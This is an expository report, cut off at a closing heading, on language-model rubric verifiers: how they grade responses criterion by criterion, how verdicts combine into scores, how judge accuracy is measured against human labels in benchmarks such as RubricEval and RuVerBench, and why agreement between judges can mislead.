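# Rubric verifiers: how language models grade responses criterion by criterion, and how far their verdicts can be trusted

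## What a rubric verifier is

A rubric verifier is a language model that grades a piece of text against a list of requirements, one requirement at a time. The text is usually a *response*, another language model's answer to a user's prompt. The list is a *rubric*, each item is a *criterion*, and the decision on one criterion for one response is a *verdict*, most often "met" or "not met". Developers combine the verdicts into a score, which they use to compare models on a benchmark or to reward a model during training.

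Most capable language models can grade responses against a rubric with only a suitable prompt. A model used this way is called a *general-purpose model*, and one fine-tuned for grading is called a *trained verifier*. Researchers call both judges, after the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes rubric grading from other LLM judging by its use of written standards, since an ordinary LLM judge typically works from implicit ones.

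The vocabulary is not settled, and the word "rubric" itself causes confusion. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "rubric" for a single criterion, so its "rubric-level" accuracy is accuracy on single verdicts. In this report, "rubric" always means the whole list of criteria.

### Why graders use checklists

A program can check some answers by comparing the result of a maths problem with the known answer, or by running tests on a piece of code. No such program exists for a travel plan, a reply to a worried patient or a party invitation with eight constraints on its wording. Researchers long scored such texts by their word overlap with a reference text, which matches human judgement poorly, and later by asking a strong model for a mark from 1 to 5. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that different judge models often disagreed about such marks, and attributed this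 to vague standards combined with the numerical scale. A mark of 3 for "fluency" also doesn't show the reader what was wrong with the text.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts grading schemes by how finely they divide quality. A holistic scheme gives one overall mark. An analytic scheme marks several dimensions separately. An atomic scheme reduces every criterion to a yes/no question. Most work on rubric verifiers concerns atomic criteria.

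There is decent evidence that yes/no questions make graders more consistent. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had three experts grade five models' responses to 50 instructions, once with a mark from 1 to 5 and once with a list of yes/no questions. For each pair of models, the researchers worked out which response each expert's grades favoured, then measured how far the three experts agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.284 with the marks and 0.532 with the questions. The experts always gave the marks first, so part of the gain may come from having already read each response once before answering the questions.

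Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect with 12 judge models: checklists raised the average agreement between them by 0.45. Consistent verdicts are useful but can still be wrong, and the correlation with human ratings improved less evenly. On a set of news summaries, it rose from 0.32 to 0.50 when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 with GPT-4 Turbo.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports experiments in which checklists sometimes failed to improve automatic grading. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang in which, on tasks that demand completeness, a judge that used a detailed rubric to give one overall mark did better than item-by-item judging. This is likely because narrow questions can miss a large omission.

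*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) trained an open judge with 13 billion parameters on about 1,000 scoring guides, each of which described one quality and what earns each mark from 1 to 5. In January 2024, Qin and colleagues published 500 instructions split by hand into 2,250 yes/no questions, and in March 2024 Lee and colleagues published shared checklists for general qualities such as coherence. In 2025, HealthBench applied the method to medicine, with 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians for 5,000 dialogues. The designs of the three earlier projects are still in use, but their judges ranged from a fine-tuned Llama 2 to GPT-4o, and the accuracy of those judges is a poor guide to what a current model can do.

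### One response, seven verdicts

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,645 prompts that tests how well models follow complicated instructions, often over many turns of conversation. In one example, the model has already suggested some hiking trails in the Ozarks, and the response being graded is a revised list. An expert wrote seven criteria, and an annotator gave a verdict and a reason for each.

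| | Criterion | Verdict | Annotator's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five to eight hikes in the Ozarks | met | There are eight |
| 2 | A section per hike, with the trail name as a bold, italic and underlined header | not met | Headers are only bold |
| 3 | One to three brief paragraphs under each header | met | Two per hike |
| 4 | Hikes in order of average duration, shortest first | met | The order is correct |
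| 5 | The duration at the end of each section | met | Every hike has a time |
| 6 | Durations in the form "Xhrs Xmins" | met | All have this form |
| 7 | New trails in place of two from the previous turn | met | Both sections are different |

The second verdict shows how strict a yes/no criterion is. The headers have one of the three required styles, but the response gets no credit for it. Under the rule Qin and colleagues state, even a minor deviation gets a "no". A "not met" can therefore mean a near miss or a complete failure.

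The seventh criterion refers to an earlier turn, so the response alone is not enough to grade it. He and colleagues therefore give the judge the full conversation, the user's latest message, the response and the rubric. The judge returns an answer to each question and a final "yes" or "no" for the rubric as a whole.

The annotator's verdicts are the *gold labels*, the reference against which researchers score a judge. Annotators work carefully, but their labels can still contain mistakes. The fifth criterion requires the duration at the end of each section, yet the annotator's reason is only that every hike has a time. The annotator may have checked the position without writing it down, but a judge that answered "not met" would be scored as wrong even if the annotator had overlooked it.

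### Who writes, who judges

In AdvancedIF, the person who writes a prompt also writes its rubric, with up to 20 criteria, and reviewers then go over the rubric several times. Conversations average six to ten criteria, depending on the category. This process is expensive, and many projects have a language model write the criteria instead.

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) collects ten published methods for generating checklists in one software library. In the simplest, a model reads the prompt and turns it into yes/no questions. In another, the model produces or receives better and worse responses, then looks for questions that distinguish them. Both methods create a new checklist for each prompt. Others create one checklist for a whole dataset, using qualities that experts have defined or reviewers' comments. An optional refining step merges duplicate questions and removes those that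 a model could not reliably enforce.

Machine-written rubrics are imperfect. He and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write criteria and compared its output with what experts had written for the same prompts. Fine-tuning raised the match from 0.639 to 0.790 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 (defined below). A score below 1 means that the model missed some expert criteria, added some that the experts had not written, or both. Even a judge that makes no mistakes cannot correct a flawed rubric, because it grades only the criteria it is given.

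In the notation of Pan and colleagues, the judge is a function that takes an instruction *x*, a response *y* and a criterion *r*, and returns 1 if *y* satisfies *r* and 0 if it does not. The person running the judge can ask for one verdict per call or all of them in a single call, and this choice affects both cost and accuracy.

Besides binary verdicts, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, supports ordered levels (such as 1 to 5) and unordered categories (such as "too short", "right" and "too long"). It also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The user then has to choose whether that answer counts as zero or partial credit, or is left out of the score.

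### From verdicts to a score

Let a rubric have *n* criteria, and let *v*ᵢ be 1 if the response meets criterion *i* and 0 if not. Three rules for combining the verdicts are common. The weighted sum in the table uses made-up weights of 3 for criteria 1 and 7 of the hiking rubric and 1 for the others.

| Rule | Formula | Hiking response |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 if every *v*ᵢ = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 |
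| Fraction met | Σ*v*ᵢ / *n* | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| Weighted sum | Σ*w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |

The same seven verdicts can produce scores from 0 to 0.91. The score also depends on the weights. If the header criterion had a weight of 3 as well, the weighted score would fall to 10/13, or 0.77.

Weights can also be negative, for faults in a response. A verdict of "met" then means that the fault is present. Rao and Callison-Burch divide the weighted sum by the total of only the positive weights and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the hiking rubric had an eighth criterion, "recommends a trail that is closed", with a weight of −3. A response that would otherwise score 10/11 would score 7/11 if it had that fault.

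A benchmark score combines the results for individual responses across the whole set of prompts. A macro average is the mean of the responses' scores. A micro average pools the criteria from all the responses and takes the share met, as Qin and colleagues do with their "decomposed requirements following ratio". If one response meets both of its 2 criteria and another meets 4 of its 8, the macro average is 0.75 and the micro average is 0.60, because the longer rubric contributes more criteria to the micro average.

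All-or-nothing scoring is by far the strictest of these rules. A model that met each criterion independently with probability 0.95 would satisfy every item in a seven-item rubric only about 70% of the time. AdvancedIF uses this rule, which is one reason the best model in its published results, GPT-5, reached only 77.9%. That figure is not comparable to a score from another benchmark that measures the fraction of criteria met.

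### Two uses, and two ways to compare

Verdicts were first used in benchmarks, and more recently in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model (the *policy*) writes responses, the verifier's verdicts are converted into a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Basing the reward on the fraction of criteria met is attractive because a response that meets six of seven criteria gets a higher reward than one that meets two.

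He and colleagues nevertheless got their best result from the all-or-nothing rule. They trained the same model, Llama 4 Maverick, with three rewards and tested each version on AdvancedIF. All-or-nothing scored 58.1, fraction met scored 53.6, and an equal mix of the two scored 55.7. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because AdvancedIF also scores all-or-nothing, so that reward matched the test exactly. The fraction-met version did better in one of the three categories, conversations with instructions carried over from earlier turns, by 64.4 to 56.4. The mixed version's category scores average 52.8, not the stated 55.7, so its place in the ranking is uncertain.

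The judging described so far is *pointwise*, meaning that the judge grades one response on its own. In *pairwise* judging, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This doesn't require an absolute standard, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems require 45 pairwise comparisons per prompt, compared with ten pointwise gradings.

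A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, and its *preference label* records which one someone preferred. These labels are far more common than verdicts on single criteria, and researchers often use them to check a pointwise judge indirectly. The judge scores both responses in each pair, and its *preference accuracy* is how often it gives the preferred response the higher score.

Zhou and Tan did this with 100 pairs of responses. GPT-5 mini wrote a checklist for each prompt, and GPT-5 graded both responses against it. With the simplest checklist-writing method, the preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and tied in 15. Ties are common with short checklists, which allow only a few scores, and how researchers count them can shift the reported preference accuracy by several points. Counting each tie as half a success would raise the accuracy here from 75% to 82.5%.

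However, a preference label records which response someone preferred overall, not whether either response met a particular criterion. People may prefer the response that meets fewer of the criteria because it is clearer, or because the rubric left out what they cared about. Low preference accuracy can therefore come from a bad judge or a bad rubric, and it is impossible to tell which from the accuracy alone.

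### Measuring the judge

The direct test compares the judge's verdicts with gold labels, criterion by criterion. Suppose annotators have labelled 200 verdicts, 160 of them "met" and 40 "not met", and a judge produces these results:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: met | 152 (true positives, TP) | 8 (false negatives, FN) | 160 |
| Gold label: not met | 20 (false positives, FP) | 20 (true negatives, TN) | 40 |

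Six measures come out of this table.

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match: (TP + TN) / total = 172/200 = 86%.
- The true positive rate is the share of met criteria that the judge recognises as met: TP / (TP + FN) = 152/160 = 95%.
- The true negative rate is the share of unmet criteria that it recognises as unmet: TN / (TN + FP) = 20/40 = 50%.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of those two rates: (95% + 50%) / 2 = 72.5%. Guessing gives 50%.
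- Macro F1 is the mean of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. F1 for "met" is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 304/332 = 0.92. F1 for "not met" is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) = 40/68 = 0.59. Their mean is 0.75.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance: (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Here *p*ₒ is the accuracy, 0.86, and *p*ₑ is the agreement that two graders would reach if each kept their own share of "met" verdicts but handed them out at random: 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716. Kappa is therefore 0.144/0.284, or 0.51.

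This judge is *lenient* because most of its errors are false "met" verdicts. A *strict* judge makes the same number of errors on the same 200 verdicts, but 26 are false "not met" and 2 are false "met". A third judge answers "met" every time without reading anything.

| | Lenient | Strict | Always "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 84% | 100% |
| True negative rate | 50% | 95% | 0% |
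| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 89% | 50% |
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0 |

Plain accuracy does not distinguish the first two judges, and it puts the third only six points behind them. Because most criteria are labeled "met", a judge can score well by rarely marking one as unmet. Pan and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy and macro F1. F1 for "met" alone would not solve the problem, because the judge that never reads anything scores 0.89 on it.

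Kappa values have customary labels, which Qin and colleagues also use: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". On this scale, the lenient judge's agreement is moderate and the strict judge's is substantial, even though the two are equally accurate.

The strict judge scores better on every measure that corrects for the imbalance, but a larger share of its "not met" verdicts are wrong. It gives 64 such verdicts, of which 26 (about 41%) are wrong, while the lenient judge gives 28, of which 8 (29%) are wrong. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference, which matters to a developer who plans to act on each "not met" verdict, for example by sending the response back for repair.

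## Testing a judge against human labels, criterion by criterion

The worked example above assumed that 200 gold labels were already available. Getting them is the expensive part of testing a judge, and the result depends heavily on which criteria are in the test set and who labels them. For instance, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is 84% on one part of a public test set and 56% on the other.

That test set is RubricEval, which Pan and colleagues released in March 2026. It covers ordinary chat, and its gold labels come from language models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a second test set, RuVerBench, in June. RuVerBench covers much longer material, and people labelled all of it.

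### Collecting the labels

Each item in such a test set consists of a task, a fixed response, one criterion and the gold label. Peng and colleagues took their tasks and criteria from four existing benchmarks and fixed the responses in advance so that every annotator and judge would grade the same text. Of their 2,458 items, 1,615 concern research reports that average about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other 843 concern the logs of coding agents, which are models that work on a software project in many steps. The logs average about 49,400 tokens and include the agent's messages, the tools it ran and their results.

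Peng and colleagues removed criteria that have no reproducible answer because they depend on taste, depend on information outside the item, or combine several independent conditions. One example is a criterion that requires "the most up-to-date information" when nothing specifies the date. About 6% of the source criteria were ambiguous or unverifiable in these ways.

The researchers then tested nine professional annotation teams on a pilot set, hired the most accurate one for each kind of material, and trained both teams on their pilot errors. The written guideline settles cases that annotators would otherwise decide differently. A paraphrase counts as meeting a criterion, but a discussion of the right topic that omits a required number or step does not. An agent's stated plan to do something doesn't prove that the agent did it. Annotators also need positive evidence to mark a criterion "met",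 not just the absence of a visible violation.

The hired teams and an internal group each labelled the whole set, without seeing each other's labels or any judge's verdicts. They agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers rechecked the rest against the evidence. All this took about 500 person-hours, or 12 minutes per item. At Peng and colleagues' reference rate of $49 an hour, each item costs about $10.

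Developers can get human labels with less work by having people check labels that a language model proposes. *RecurSE* (2026) did this for 100 examples, although an annotator who sees a proposed verdict first may be inclined to accept it. Developers can also reuse labels from existing benchmarks. *Rubricon* (2026) checked its verifier on more than 3,400 expert verdicts from ProfBench, and *RubriX* (2026) draws on six human-labelled sets, including HealthBench. Reused labels are a good guide only if their criteria resemble the ones the developer will use.

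The test's precision depends mostly on how many examples it has of the rarer verdict. In RuVerBench's coding logs, 698 criteria are met and only 145 are not. If a judge correctly marks 85% of those 145 as unmet, chance alone could move that figure by about six points in either direction, and the balanced accuracy by about three. Adding more met criteria would hardly reduce this uncertainty. The problem is worse in small samples. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a judge that matched the human label on 43 of 45 responses for one criterion but had a kappa of only 0.65, because nearly all the labels were the same.

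Researchers also need a rule for items on which the judge returns no usable verdict. Peng and colleagues assign a random verdict and keep the item in the count. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, leave such items out, which helps a judge that fails to give a verdict mainly on hard items. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test in which judges compare two responses on each criterion, reports the share of valid verdicts separately.

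### RubricEval: gold labels from models

Pan and colleagues started with 20,685 criteria from six benchmarks, all of which people had written or checked. A randomly chosen open model wrote the response to each instruction, so the failures are ones that models really produce, whereas some earlier test sets relied on planted errors. The labelling had three steps.

1. Four base judges (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) graded each response against its whole rubric. Where all four agreed on a criterion, the researchers discarded it.
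2. The same judges graded each remaining criterion on its own and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the gold label, and the criterion joined a subset called EASY, with 2,034 items.
3. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the base judges' reasons on the criteria still in dispute. If both reached the same verdict, it became the gold label in the HARD subset, with 1,452 items. The researchers discarded the rest.

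They chose this procedure after trying several on 506 items with human labels. When the four judges were unanimous, they were right 96.6% of the time. On disputed items, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time and o3 alone 79.9%. The two reasoning models were right on 85.4% of disputed items when they used the procedure in step 3.

To check the finished labels, two annotators graded 160 randomly chosen items and settled their differences by discussion. Their verdicts matched the model-made labels on 85.0% of the items, with a kappa of 0.702. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 79% to 90%. If about 15% of the labels are wrong, a judge that always agreed with the two annotators would score only about 85% against them.

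The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the judges, as published in March 2026. A dash means Pan and colleagues did not report a score for that judge on that subset.

| Judge | EASY | HARD | Part in making the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8 | Decided the HARD labels |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6 | Decided the HARD labels |
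| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 | None |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1 | Base judge |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 | Base judge |

GPT-4o was a common choice of judge in instruction-following benchmarks, but on HARD it does little better than guessing. The last column matters as much as the scores, because HARD includes only criteria whose labels o3 had agreed with. o3's score of 84.8 therefore largely measures how often o3, judging alone, repeats the verdict it gave after reading four other models' reasons.

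A rough calculation supports this suspicion. If a judge is right with probability *a*, a label is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, the two match with probability *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). With *h* = 0.85 and a match rate of 0.848, *a* is 0.997, which would mean o3 is almost always right on the hardest items in the set. Far more likely, o3 shares many of the labels' mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) generalizes this correction, but its version also requires independent errors and known annotator error rates.

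The base judges' scores are biased in the opposite direction. HARD contains only items on which the four judges disagreed, so at least one was wrong each time, and their average accuracy at that stage could not exceed 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55.7 is therefore a poor estimate of how it would do on ordinary criteria.

### RuVerBench: gold labels from people

RuVerBench avoids this circularity because no judge took part in the labelling. Peng and colleagues ran the proprietary judges in April and May 2026. The table shows some of the 18 judges they tested and, for comparison, the two groups of annotators. Each figure is the balanced accuracy averaged over four categories of criteria.

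| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

A small open model such as Qwen3.5-9B comes within seven points of the best judge on research reports but is 18 points behind on coding logs. The logs are seven times as long as the reports, and the evidence for one criterion may be spread across several tool calls, failed attempts and repairs.

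The weakest categories also differ. On the reports, judges do worst on criteria about reasoning and factual content, and best on format. GPT-5.4, for example, scores 95.1 on format and 86.4 on reasoning. On the logs, judges do worst on whether the agent used its tools properly and whether it followed the project's rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 87.8 on planning but 72.1 on tool use. The tool-use category has only about 90 items, though, and if a typical share of them are unmet, one wrong verdict on an unmet item lowers a judge's score by about three points.

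How the judges rank also depends somewhat on which model wrote the text. When Peng and colleagues ranked the judges separately for each model that had produced the coding logs, the rankings correlated at 0.78 to 0.89.

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published RuVerBench scores for later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. The closest substitute is HealthBench, where the gold label is the majority verdict of several physicians. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested three cheaper models on a sample of it and found plain accuracies of 70.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 76.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 79.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used a panel of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, whose majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.68. These scores are lower than those of older models on RuVerBench, but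 the gap probably comes more from the labels than from the judges. Physicians often disagree about HealthBench criteria, whereas Peng and colleagues removed the criteria most likely to divide annotators from RuVerBench.

### What the judges get wrong

Peng and colleagues read the leading judges' wrong verdicts and justifications, and found two main patterns. In the first, which they call *partial satisfaction*, the judge accepts incomplete evidence as if it met the whole criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and its industry diversification. The row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead, but Qwen3.5-27B marked the criterion as met.

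The other pattern is *requirement expansion*, in which the judge adds a condition that is not in the criterion. One report described GitHub's filters for suggestions that match public code. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "not met" because the report had not explicitly called the filters a necessary mitigation measure.

In one of the odder errors, a criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is usually sensible, but it did not meet this criterion.

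Partial satisfaction makes a judge lenient, while requirement expansion makes it strict. Which effect is stronger can depend on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding logs and lenient on research reports, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. A judge's leaning measured on one kind of text may therefore not hold for another.

RubricEval sorted the criteria into 13 types and tested four judges. Most of the judges did worse than usual on criteria about staying on topic, following a format, general quality, completing a task and keeping to a persona. The persona criteria illustrate why, since it is unclear exactly what a response must do to sound like "a painfully shy 11 year old girl". The gold label on such criteria may be as doubtful as the verdict. Other weaknesses were specific to one model. GPT-4o was right on only 61% of criteria about the order of items, while gpt-oss-120b was right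 on 95%.

The leading judges also tend to fail on different items. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by 16.1% on average on the research reports and by 20.6% on the coding logs. Peng and colleagues conclude that good judges are not interchangeable even when their scores are similar, which seems right. But if overlap means shared errors as a share of all the errors that either judge made, the judges are wrong together much more often than chance would predict. Two judges that were each wrong on 7% of criteria, independently of each other, would have an overlap of only about 4%.

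### How well do people do?

A judge's rate of agreement with human labels is easier to interpret next to the rate at which people agree with each other on the same items. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers graded the same answers as the judge, a Brazilian model called Sabiá. Over 200 criteria, the reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time (kappa 0.82). The judge agreed with one reviewer 89.5% of the time (kappa 0.69) and with the other 87.0% (kappa 0.64). Most of its errors were marking criteria as met when they were not. The gap between human and judge agreement was smaller in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where annotators checked whether responses showed particular undesirable behaviours. They agreed with one another on 88.9% of comparisons and with the judge on 86.7%.

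These comparisons are fair because they compare one person with another, and then one person with the judge. Many studies instead compare the judge with the pooled verdict of several people, which makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose three annotators and a judge are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another. Any two annotators agree on 82% of items. The majority of the three is right 97% of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority on 88% of items. The judge appears to beat the annotators by six points, although it is only as accurate as they are.

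The remedy is to test a person the same way as the judge. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, hold out each annotator in turn and measure how well that person agrees with the pooled rating of the others. They applied this to three earlier studies of judges in software engineering, in which people and models had rated items such as code summaries and commit messages on five-point scales. By this standard, the best judge in each original study did worse than a human overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

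RuVerBench's human reference has a different flaw. The published figures, 94.5 for research reports and 90.5 for coding logs, average the scores of two groups of annotators, whose labels were also used to make the gold labels. Where the groups agreed, their shared label became the gold label, so both counted as right. Where they disagreed, adjudication made one right and the other wrong. They disagreed on 9.6% of the items, so their average plain accuracy had to be 95.2%, however many mistakes they shared. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 94.7 on the reports therefore doesn't show that it has overtaken people. The average for the logs also leaves out a gap of about eight points between the groups, with GPT-5.4 scoring three points above the internal group and five below the hired one.

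Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The same judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality being rated, and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' ratings were not random, since any one crowdworker's correlated at about 0.62 with the rest of the group's. But those ratings depended on which article the summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it.

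High agreement among annotators therefore does not prove that they are applying the criterion as its author meant it. The case is extreme, and it concerns broad qualities such as coherence. Yes/no requirements leave less room for private interpretations, but they still leave some. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answer, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high.

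### What the choice of items hides

RubricEval contains 17% of the criteria that Pan and colleagues collected. Even its EASY subset consists of criteria on which four good judges had disagreed at first. This selection makes sense for a test meant to separate strong judges from weak ones, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of everyday accuracy. GPT-4o was right on 71% of the test items. If it were right on 96% of the criteria left out, a made-up but plausible figure, its accuracy over the whole collection would be about 92%.

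The discarded criteria are also not all easy, because an item was dropped if all four base judges made the same mistake on it in the first pass. If they all made the same mistake in the second pass, it became the gold label. RubricEval therefore measures how judges differ but detects almost none of the errors they share.

RuVerBench's filter favours the judges by removing criteria that people could not label reliably. Deployed rubrics contain such criteria, and a judge still has to give a verdict on them. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved very differently when the prompt left the criterion's meaning open, and more alike when a more detailed prompt spelled it out. The models had interpreted the vague wording differently, and neither was necessarily wrong. A test set without vague criteria cannot reveal such differences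 in interpretation.

The filter is also likely to remove compound criteria. It might have removed the header criterion in the hiking example, which asked for bold, italic and underlined text at once.

The effect is stronger if researchers keep only the items on which all annotators agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation and were unanimous on only about a quarter of the items. The judge reached 0.93 on those with a yes/no question, but its performance fell as human agreement fell, so a developer who reported only the unanimous items would be reporting results for the easiest quarter of the data.

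Selecting the disputed items instead causes the opposite problem by lowering the human baseline. He, Shan and colleagues point out that annotators necessarily score badly on items chosen because they disagreed about them. The judge played no part in the selection, so its score is not lowered in this way. To test how much this matters, they put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected items on which the other raters disagreed. That person also seemed to outperform the panel on contested code summaries, so He, Shan and colleagues do not accept GPT-4 Turbo's apparent advantage there as evidence of better judgement.

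### Can judges check one another?

Comparing several judges avoids the expense of human labels, but the judges often disagree. For *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges graded identical responses from 14 models. Averaged over the models, Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge passed 68.1% of tasks, gpt-oss-120b 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. Without human labels, we can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient or GPT-5.5 too strict.

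Agreement between judges is some evidence that a verdict is right. In the trial by Pan and colleagues, verdicts on which four judges agreed were right far more often than majority verdicts on disputed items. But agreement cannot reveal an error that all the judges make, and such errors are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. By the study's estimate, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The study used a classification task, but rubric judges also tend to make the same errors as one another.

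Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models often repeated the confident errors of Jev, a classifier that works differently, returning a probability for each permitted answer and writing no reasoning. On the 84 rating errors that Jev made with the most confidence, 96% of the language models' verdicts were the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On HealthBench's yes/no criteria, the language models repeated 44% of a second classifier's confident errors, against an expected 25%. Some of these "errors" may be doubtful labels, because human raters had also disagreed on most of the ones Jev made.

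In the same study, four judges (Jev and three language models) agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven sets that used ordered levels. On a set of essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. Human raters gave levels 4 and 5 in 36% of their ratings, while no judge did so in more than about 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention. Judges given only the text of a criterion have no access to any such conventions, so a second judge would miss them too.

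In an October 2026 study, Han and Kim tested whether making judges agree more with each other also makes them agree more with people. They reasoned that judges disagree where a rubric is unclear, so rewriting the unclear parts should improve the verdicts without new human labels. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split the rubrics for news summaries and chat dialogues into smaller criteria, while HealthBench's 34 official criteria stayed as they were. Five judges graded a development sample, and the editor rewrote the 23 criteria on which they disagreed most. As a control, it also rewrote 23 other criteria in the same way.

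On the news summaries, the procedure raised agreement among the judges, as intended. Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The control edits had almost no effect, so the gain came from picking the contested criteria rather than from rewriting alone. But the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve. The rank correlation changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

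The other two datasets showed no clear effect on either measure. The HealthBench result is weak evidence because the editor had changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test items. On all three datasets, judges agreed with people slightly more after the control edits than after the targeted edits, although each difference could be due to chance. Han and Kim caution that they did not test for equivalence, so a small benefit remains possible. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have made the new wording especially easy for those judges to agree on.

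Their explanation is that the editor has to pick one reading of an unclear criterion with no information about which one the annotators had in mind. If it picks the wrong one, the judges will agree with each other and still be wrong.

In one of their preliminary checks, two judges agreed on a plain mistake. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. Han and Kim wrote a response containing only a follow-up question, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna marked the criterion as met. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, then gave the opposite verdict. A program that only counts matching verdicts records this as a success, although a person who reads the explanation notices the error at once.

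Checks without gold labels can help rule out bad judges. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared three local models with two commercial ones, and tested whether any judge favoured its own model family. These checks exposed responses that had been cut off and a commercial judge that reported hallucinations no other judge reported. Two local judges passed the comparison on most measures. DeShong and colleagues note that this only narrows the choice of judges, because judges that agree can share the same bias. Experts have not yet graded responses independently, which is the last stage of the procedure.

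*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same distinction for reliability statistics, which describe how consistently a set of criteria behaves but cannot replace gold labels for measuring a judge's accuracy or its rates of false "met" and false "not met" verdicts on each criterion. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find the unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels, or the annotators' original instructions, to decide what those criteria should mean.

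## Prompts, batching and repeated votes

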